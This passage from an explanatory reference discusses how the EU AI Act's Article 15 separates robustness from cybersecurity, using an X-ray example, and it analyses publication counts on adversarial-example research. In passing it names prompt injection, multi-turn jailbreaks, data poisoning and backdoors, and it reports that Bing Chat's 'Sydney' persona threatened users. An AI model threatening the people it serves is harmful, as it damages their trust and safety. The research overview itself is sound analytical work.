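Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15 sets duties for systems, while researchers mostly test models. A system with a fragile model might comply if it sends doubtful cases to a person, and one with a hardened model might fail to comply if anyone can bypass the model. A model's robustness score is therefore not enough to determine whether the system complies, which is consistent with the advice of Apruzzese and colleagues to assess whole systems.

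The Act does not define "model flaws". If the term covers any weakness in a model, then a failure in fog is also a cybersecurity matter, and the distinction between the two paragraphs largely disappears. Finally, paragraph 4 calls for "technical and organisational measures", such as staff training, whereas paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions. A provider presumably cannot ignore staff passwords when defending against attackers. The committee drafting the cybersecurity standard seems to agree, since the scope of its draft, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, includes organisational solutions.

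### A new scanner and a manipulated scan

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. It finds 94 of every 100 tumours in images from the machines that produced its training data. After a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the software finds only 81 of every 100. Nolte and colleagues also use a new X-ray machine as an example of distribution shift.

This failure falls under paragraph 4, though imperfectly, because nobody chose the machine to fool the software. A new machine that works well is better described as an inconsistency between the training data and the hospital, or as one of the "unexpected situations" in Recital 75, than as an error or a fault. The drop also raises a question under paragraph 1, which requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to stay consistent over the system's life.

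The provider could offer test results for each make of machine, including some makes that it left out of training. These results would be better evidence about the new machine than a score on generic blur and noise, since robustness to artificial corruptions often doesn't carry over to new photographs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems* also suggests stress tests on unusual cases, monitoring that detects changes in the incoming data, and deliberate faults introduced under controlled conditions. The provider could also show that the software sends images unlike its training data to a radiologist instead of reading them itself.

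The software's instructions also matter, because if they restrict it to certain machines, the provider can argue that the hospital used it outside its intended purpose. That argument would be reasonable for a rare machine, but weak for one that most hospitals are about to buy.

If an intruder in the hospital's network alters an X-ray so that the software misses a tumour, paragraph 5 applies. The evidence should begin with a threat model that states who could alter an image, at what point and why. The provider could then report how the software performs under attacks designed to fool it, including those that visibly change the image. A certificate would help only with changes within its stated bound.

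Much of the evidence could concern parts of the system other than the model, because paragraph 5 covers detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. For example, the X-ray machine could sign each image cryptographically, and the software could reject any image that had changed since. This would stop the intruder without any change to the model. It wouldn't help against someone who took over the X-ray machine itself, or against a doctor who placed an object in front of it to get a false diagnosis. A doctor at the hospital may not be an "unauthorised third party", so it is unclear whether the paragraph covers attacks by insiders.

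### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and stricter ones for those that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then.

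Article 55 requires providers to test their models and reduce the risks they find, but it doesn't set a level of resistance that a model must reach. A fixed level would have been difficult to enforce because jailbreaks are hard to score. Nolte and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no matching robustness duty. A provider must therefore look for attacks that could cause large-scale harm, but Article 55 doesn't require it to check whether typos change the model's answers. If another company builds the model into a high-risk recruitment system, Article 15 requires the provider of that system to deal with the typos.

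### Standards that don't exist yet

Article 15 contains no thresholds. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of what number corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness, which the provider has to answer.

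Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items, so the standards keep the law's separation. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submit it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the requirements the standard covers.

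According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, the committee had published its standard on quality management by July 2026, but its standards on cybersecurity, risk management and human oversight were still in development. The data sheet lists 17 of the committee's 35 unfinished projects. None of the 17 is mainly about robustness, though one of the other 18 may be. An international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks already exists, but following it doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

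The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further along. Its public enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and its listing gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. Its scope repeats the list of attacks in paragraph 5. According to that scope, the standard will also provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is good enough.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the formal vote when an enquiry has a positive outcome. In those cases they defer comments from the enquiry to the next version, so providers may keep using a weak test until then, even if reviewers have spotted it.

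### The new dates

Partly because the standards were delayed, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as products or parts of products. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun for the first group.

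The 2028 date applies to the X-ray software because medical devices remain among the products to which the Act applies directly. The duties that apply to it may still change, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit parts of Article 15 for those products.

Software already on the market before the 2028 date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage improvements. If retraining a model to handle the new X-ray machine counted as a significant change, the company might have to comply with the whole Act, which it could avoid by leaving the fault alone.

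### Gains and risks of the split

The main benefit of separate duties is that a provider can't use success at one to excuse failure at the other. X-ray software can score well on many makes of machine and still be vulnerable to tampering, or resist small perturbations and still fail on a new machine. Errors and attacks also need different remedies, as the signed images show, and different experts to apply them.

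The split also lets providers reuse work. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Recital 77 keeps the robustness and accuracy requirements separate, so the provider still has to show those. (Medical devices can't use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.)

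Errors in noise and errors under attack can have a common cause, so separate teams risk treating the symptoms of a single weakness. Suppose the X-ray software adds up evidence from the anatomy and from the fine grain of the image, and reports a tumour if the total is above 0. For one patient, the anatomy contributes +1 and the grain +2, for a total of +3. The new machine smooths its images, which changes the grain's contribution to −2 and the total to −1, so the software misses the tumour. An intruder who rewrites the grain on an image from an old machine can cause the same error by pushing the grain's contribution to −4 and the total to −3.

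The robustness team could add 2 to every score from the new machine, bringing the total back to +1. The security team could require signed images. Each team would then have evidence for its own paragraph, but the software would still depend on grain, and might fail again when the hospital updated its image-processing software. If the company retrained the model to ignore grain, the total would be +1 in all three cases. The software would lose some accuracy, because the grain on images from the old machines had helped it find tumours whose anatomy was unclear.

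Article 15 does not prevent a provider from testing for errors and attacks together, and paragraph 1 requires it to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at once. The recruitment checklist also includes a question about whether cybersecurity measures affect the other requirements. This question matters because adversarial training, which a security team might add to comply with paragraph 5, can make a model perform worse in fog or at low contrast. Separate standards could easily omit the question if each one covers only errors or only attacks.

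The division also depends on intent, which may not be clear from an image. If the software misreads a batch of unusually grainy X-rays, the hospital may not know whether a machine is faulty or somebody has tampered with the files. The provider has to prepare for both errors and attacks, so it doesn't need to know the cause to design the system. However, an authority investigating the failure may need to know the cause to decide which paragraph the provider breached.

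## What publication counts show about research attention

The EU AI Act requires companies to prepare for both errors and attacks, but researchers choose their own problems. Since 2018, Gilmer, Hendrycks, Drenkow and their co-authors have urged researchers to look beyond small perturbations and study realistic attackers, unforeseen attacks or natural conditions. Several groups have counted papers, which is one way to check whether researchers did so. Their results disagree, largely because they searched different sources for different terms.

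### How a count can mislead

Suppose researchers publish $N$ machine-learning papers in a year, and a share $s$ of them concern adversarial examples under some fixed definition. A counting method catches a share $h$ of those papers and also picks up $w$ papers about other things. The count is

$$C=N\,s\,h+w.$$

In an invented example, 10,000 papers are published in one year, and 4% are on the topic. The method finds 90% of those and wrongly includes 40 others, so the count is 400. A few years later, 30,000 papers are published, and only 2% are on the topic. The method still finds 90% of those but wrongly includes 260 others because the label has become looser, so the count is 800.

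The count has doubled, but the topic's share of research has halved. The number of papers actually on the topic has risen from 400 to 600, and more than half of the increase in the count comes from papers about something else. Growth, a change in share and a change in meaning can therefore happen together, and we can't tell from the total alone which of them occurred.

### Clusters of papers that cite one another

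Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, counted robustness papers for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSET keeps a map of science that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite which. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword such as "adversarial example" or "safe exploration". They found 42, read samples of titles and abstracts, and kept eight. Three of the eight were about robustness:

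| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, almost exclusively | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors, with some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine-learning systems, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |

The first cluster has 72% of the papers in the table, and the other two also include work on adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

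Their keyword search can't test that suggestion. They define robustness to include accidental failures, such as those caused by using a model in a setting it wasn't trained for. But they left "distributional shift" off the keyword list because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning. The list also has no term for corrupted images or new environments. The search could have missed thousands of papers on adapting models to new hospitals or cities if those papers didn't use any of the listed terms.

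Grouping papers by citation probably adds to the imbalance. The two most cited papers in the robustness clusters are Szegedy et al. (2013) and Goodfellow et al. (2014), and a field with such well-known founding papers easily forms one large cluster. Research on snow, new scanners and changing patient populations may be spread across the driving and medical literatures, where no single cluster would stand out.

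A follow-up study for CSET, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023), did search for "robustness", along with 12 other terms related to trustworthy AI. It kept the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of papers used any of these terms. Toney and Probasco described six of the clusters as about adversarial attacks and none as mainly about distribution shift. Yet AI papers that mention robustness appeared in 8,758 clusters. The word is common across AI research, but the study of attacks is much more concentrated than other research on robustness.

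Toney and Probasco also found that researchers had changed how they describe work on attacks. Their main adversarial cluster began to grow quickly around 2017. From then until 2021, the share of its papers with at least one of the 13 terms in the title or abstract rose from 25% to 57%, and "robustness" was the most common term. A search for "robustness" would therefore have found a growing share of the papers on attacks even if their number had stayed the same. In the formula above, $h$ went up. This also affects the 2021 review by Drenkow and colleagues, in which nearly half of the excluded studies dealt only with attacks.

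### Searches with other words

ICLR, one of the biggest machine-learning conferences, publishes both accepted and rejected papers, so a count of its submissions reflects what researchers work on more than what reviewers like. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) collected all 24,445 usable submissions from 2017 to 2024 and used author-chosen keywords to sort 53.4% of them into 45 classes.

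The "adversarial" class has 870 ICLR submissions, making it the second largest after reinforcement learning. The "out-of-distribution" class, which includes distribution shift, has 275, about a third as many.

The ratio shrinks if papers that describe changed data in other terms are included. Another 124 papers have the keyword "domain generalization" and 176 have "domain adaptation", which González-Márquez and Kobak class as "transfer learning". Adding them brings the number of papers on changed data to at most 575, since some papers use several of these keywords, and lowers the ratio to about 1.5 to 1. A further 175 papers, classed as "robustness", could belong to either side. The adversarial class is also too broad, because it includes keywords such as "adversarial learning", which researchers also use for generative adversarial networks (GANs), a way of generating images by training two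 networks against each other.

Attacks were probably the larger topic at ICLR, but these keywords can give a ratio of 3 to 1 or one close to 1 to 1. The classes also omit nearly half of the submissions.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and sorted them by the kind of risk they address. Noise and outliers formed the largest of the eight groups, while adversarial attacks came sixth and changing distributions seventh.

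Their search included "robust", as the 2021 review's did, so that term does not explain the difference. They searched databases covering many disciplines and required each paper to be motivated by a need for safe AI. They also included older methods such as support vector machines, and their largest group includes work on wrong labels and outliers, which Drenkow and colleagues excluded as faults in the training data. Because the two reviews cover different literatures, someone could accurately cite the 2021 review to argue that researchers neglect accidental errors, or this one to argue the opposite.

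### More papers and a smaller share

González-Márquez and Kobak also drew a map of the ICLR papers, placing those with similar abstracts close together, and coloured each paper by year. They judged from the map, without yearly percentages, that adversarial examples had lost popularity by 2024. This is still the most direct evidence available that the topic's share fell.

Researchers continued to publish many papers on adversarial examples after 2019. Nicholas Carlini's public list of these papers had more than 1,000 entries, according to his reading guide, last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018). The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement from a research group at Waseda University in Japan. It therefore grew by an average of at most about 2,200 papers a year.

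The Waseda University group has continued the list with an automatic classifier, a program trained on Carlini's entries to recognize words typical of such papers. The group added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 2,900 a year. It added 220 in July 2026 and 226 in August, slightly below the average of about 244 a month.

The figures of 2,200 and 2,900 show that research on adversarial examples remained large, but not whether it grew over the last two years. The first is an average over almost six years in which the field was presumably expanding, so the last year of Carlini's count may already have reached 2,900. The method also changed in September 2025.

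The rising paper counts are compatible with the falling share at ICLR because machine learning as a whole grew so fast. If papers on a topic rise from 100 to 150 while all papers rise from 1,000 to 3,000, the topic grows by half but its share falls from 10% to 5%.

### What the list contained in August 2026

The list includes new papers that the classifier scores at 40% or higher. On papers held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, meaning that a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list scored higher than a randomly chosen other paper 99.8% of the time.

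Most papers on any given day have nothing to do with adversarial examples, so even a classifier with a small error rate can let in many unrelated ones. As a hypothetical example, if 200 of 20,000 papers belonged on the list and the classifier wrongly accepted 0.5% of the rest, it would add 99 papers that didn't belong. The real August list includes papers on detecting malicious database queries, on hiding which websites people visit through the Tor network, and on Spectre, an attack on computer processors.

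The list is in order of score, so its first titles are mostly traditional attacks and defences. A count made for this reference instead took every fourth title from August 2026, starting with the fourth, which gives 56 of the 226. It used titles alone and put each in the first category below that fitted:

| Category, in the order applied | Titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Training data:* the title names poisoned or unlearnable data, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | 8 | 14% |
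| *Theft:* copying a model or extracting private information | 3 | 5% |
| *Robots:* attacks on robots or the models that control them | 3 | 5% |
| *Language models:* any other attack on a language model or an agent built on one, or its safety or security | 14 | 25% |
| *Altered inputs:* attacks on the inputs of any other model, or adversarial examples and adversarial training in general | 14 | 25% |
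| *Unclear:* everything else, including titles that only say "robust" | 14 | 25% |

Models that take pictures or speech as well as text count as language models here. With 56 titles, each 25% share could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction by chance, and another reader might reasonably classify several titles differently.

A quarter of the titles on the list are about the traditional kind of adversarial example, an altered input to something other than a language model. Including every unclear title would raise that share to half. The altered inputs include changes to network traffic and clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector. The language-model titles include one about a fake login page that misleads a web agent, and several about prompt injection or conversations that weaken a model's safeguards over many turns.

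Most of the list fits Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example. Poisoning and model theft don't, because poisoning changes the training data and model theft needn't cause any error. The list's label has therefore come to mean roughly "attacks on machine learning".

The cut-off also affects the mix, and a stricter one would have made the field look more traditional. Ten of the 14 altered-input titles are in the top half of the sample, compared with six of the 14 language-model titles. One would expect this pattern because the classifier was trained on Carlini's older entries and gives its highest scores to papers that resemble them.

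The sample covers only one month, so measuring how the mix has changed would require applying the same rule to another month, such as August 2019. Only one of the 56 titles indicates whether an attack has a norm bound, so we also can't estimate from this sample how many researchers still follow what Gilmer and colleagues called the standard rules.

The sample shows little sign of a shift towards the attacks that companies report. Four of the 56 titles (7%) concern network intrusion or financial fraud, close to the 5% that Apruzzese and colleagues found for similar topics in security papers from 2019–2021. The two figures come from different kinds of papers and are each based on about four cases, so they don't establish a trend.

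### Papers accepted at three conferences

A 2026 tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, since 2019. A language model read each title and abstract and decided whether the paper was about AI safety. Its yearly totals show a steep rise:

| Year | Share on AI safety | Number on AI safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
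| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 298 are on adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, passed it in 2023 and now has 657 papers.

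Some of this apparent shift away from adversarial robustness may be research on attacks moving to a category with a newer name. The tracker has separate categories for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults (286 papers), and for safeguards (199). Together with adversarial robustness, these have 783 papers, more than interpretability.

Researchers also continued to publish on adversarial robustness after 2023. At least 134 of the 298 papers on the topic would have to date from 2024 or later, even if every safety paper from 2019 to 2022 and just under half of those from 2023 had been about it.

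The early totals are also far too small to cover ordinary research on adversarial images. The tracker lists 105 safety papers in total for 2020–2022. González-Márquez and Kobak found 870 ICLR submissions in their adversarial class for 2017–2024. They found no systematic difference in acceptance rates between topics, so at the overall rate of about 31%, ICLR alone would have accepted about 270 of the adversarial submissions. Many of these papers must fall outside the tracker's safety class, which is meant for work on risks from advanced AI and on models that pursue the wrong goals.

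The tracker puts research on reliability in a separate class, together with truthfulness and explanation. A paper on robustness to snow or new scanners would normally go there, if it went into any special class. Because the tracker doesn't count work on attacks and work on natural conditions in the same class, it can't show whether researchers moved from one to the other.

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety vary just as widely. Toner and Acharya's clusters imply less than 1%, *The state of global AI safety research* from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gives 2%, and the tracker's average is 4.2%. Each estimate uses a different definition and a different set of papers, so together they are not evidence of a rise from 1% to 4%.

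### Research published by AI companies

Conference papers come mostly from universities and companies, so a separate count of company research is useful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one category. Ten papers (13%) were on robustness, compared with 31 on learning from human feedback and 19 on models' inner workings.

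The count's robustness category includes unusual inputs as well as attacks, so the ten papers could be mostly about either. The count also excludes Google Brain until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, so for about half of the period it omits the group that most of the 2018 critique's authors came from.

Delaney and colleagues add that companies may keep research on robustness unpublished, because describing a defence can help people get around it. This concern applies far more to research on attacks, such as work on filters against dangerous requests, than to research on accidents, such as how a model copes with typos. Published papers could therefore understate company research on attacks in particular, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

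### The calls and other causes

Toner and Acharya found rapid growth between 2018 and 2020 in both the United States and China, in clusters dominated by adversarial examples. Most of the entries on Carlini's list also date from after the 2018 critique. If the critique had persuaded many researchers to stop studying small perturbations, one might expect growth to have slowed soon afterwards. Perhaps growth would have been even faster without the critique, but the counts give no evidence of that.

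In 2025, Rando and colleagues were still asking researchers to say whether their work was about security or science, which would have been odd if most papers already made that clear. This makes it less likely that the critique changed how people study attacks without changing how many do.

A simpler explanation for the later fall in popularity at ICLR is that researchers moved to newer kinds of model. On the same map, González-Márquez and Kobak saw GANs, variational autoencoders and recurrent neural networks lose popularity, while diffusion models became fashionable and large language models came to dominate language research. Researchers didn't leave recurrent networks because of a critique of threat models, and that may not be why much of the work on adversarial images lost share either.

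The timing in the tracker also fits the explanation that language models drove the increase in safety papers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. This was the first big jump in the series, and it came more than five years after the critique. A delay of about a year after ChatGPT's release is reasonable because papers take months to write and review.

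Research on attacks also became broader because of language models. Norm bounds don't carry over to text, so researchers who started working on jailbreaks had to drop them, whether or not they had read Gilmer and colleagues. Much of what the critics asked for therefore happened because the technology changed.

Companies had reasons to care about robustness that didn't depend on an academic argument about norms. Delaney and colleagues point to the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose "Sydney" persona threatened users and hurt the company's reputation. They also expect robustness to help companies sell AI for high-stakes uses and satisfy regulators.

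The calls probably had more influence through the benchmarks their authors built than through their arguments. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh picked two influential papers on noise and outliers by citation count, and one was Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. A benchmark gives other researchers a test to run and a number to report, so it can change what they do more easily than an argument that their threat model is unrealistic. But a benchmark's citations don't show that its users would otherwise have studied attacks. Neither does the rise in publications on corruptions that Wang and colleagues recorded, because they had no matching series for attacks.

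On present evidence, language models explain the move away from attacks on images better than the calls to widen the research agenda do. It is not known whether researchers also moved from studying attacks to studying natural conditions, because none of these counts tracks both over time with the same method.

### A count that could answer the question

A better count would use ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2026, because they include rejected papers and are open to everyone. It would need five steps:

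1. Search titles and abstracts for the vocabulary of both sides, including "adversarial", "attack", "jailbreak", "corruption", "distribution shift", "out-of-distribution", "domain generalization" and "domain adaptation".
2. Take a random sample of the papers that the search did not find, and read them to estimate how many it missed each year.
3. Have two people classify each paper by the experiments in it, without knowing its year. They would record whether the inputs changed within a norm bound, by some other attack, or without an attacker, and whether the model handled images, text or something else. A paper could have more than one answer.
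4. Report the number of papers of each kind, their share of all submissions, and their share of robustness papers.
5. Whenever a paper cites one of the calls, read the passage and record whether the authors give it as a reason for their choice of problem.

Reading every paper would be slow, but a sample would be enough for years with many papers. A sample of about 390 papers from each of two years would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% between them. The early years may have fewer papers than that, so the readers could go through them all.

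The most telling figure would be for image models alone. Let $a_t$ be the number of papers in year $t$ that test only norm-bounded attacks on such models, and $b_t$ the number that test only changes without an attacker. The share

$$R_t=\frac{a_t}{a_t+b_t}$$

doesn't depend on how fast machine learning grows or how many people switch to language models, provided that researchers in both groups switch at similar rates. If $R_t$ fell between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and authors cited the calls as their reason, that would be good evidence that the calls worked. If it stayed level while $a_t$ and $b_t$ both lost share of all submissions after 2022, language models would be the likelier cause. A fall in $R_t$ without any such citations would be harder to interpret, because new benchmarks or a run of broken defences could have produced it too.
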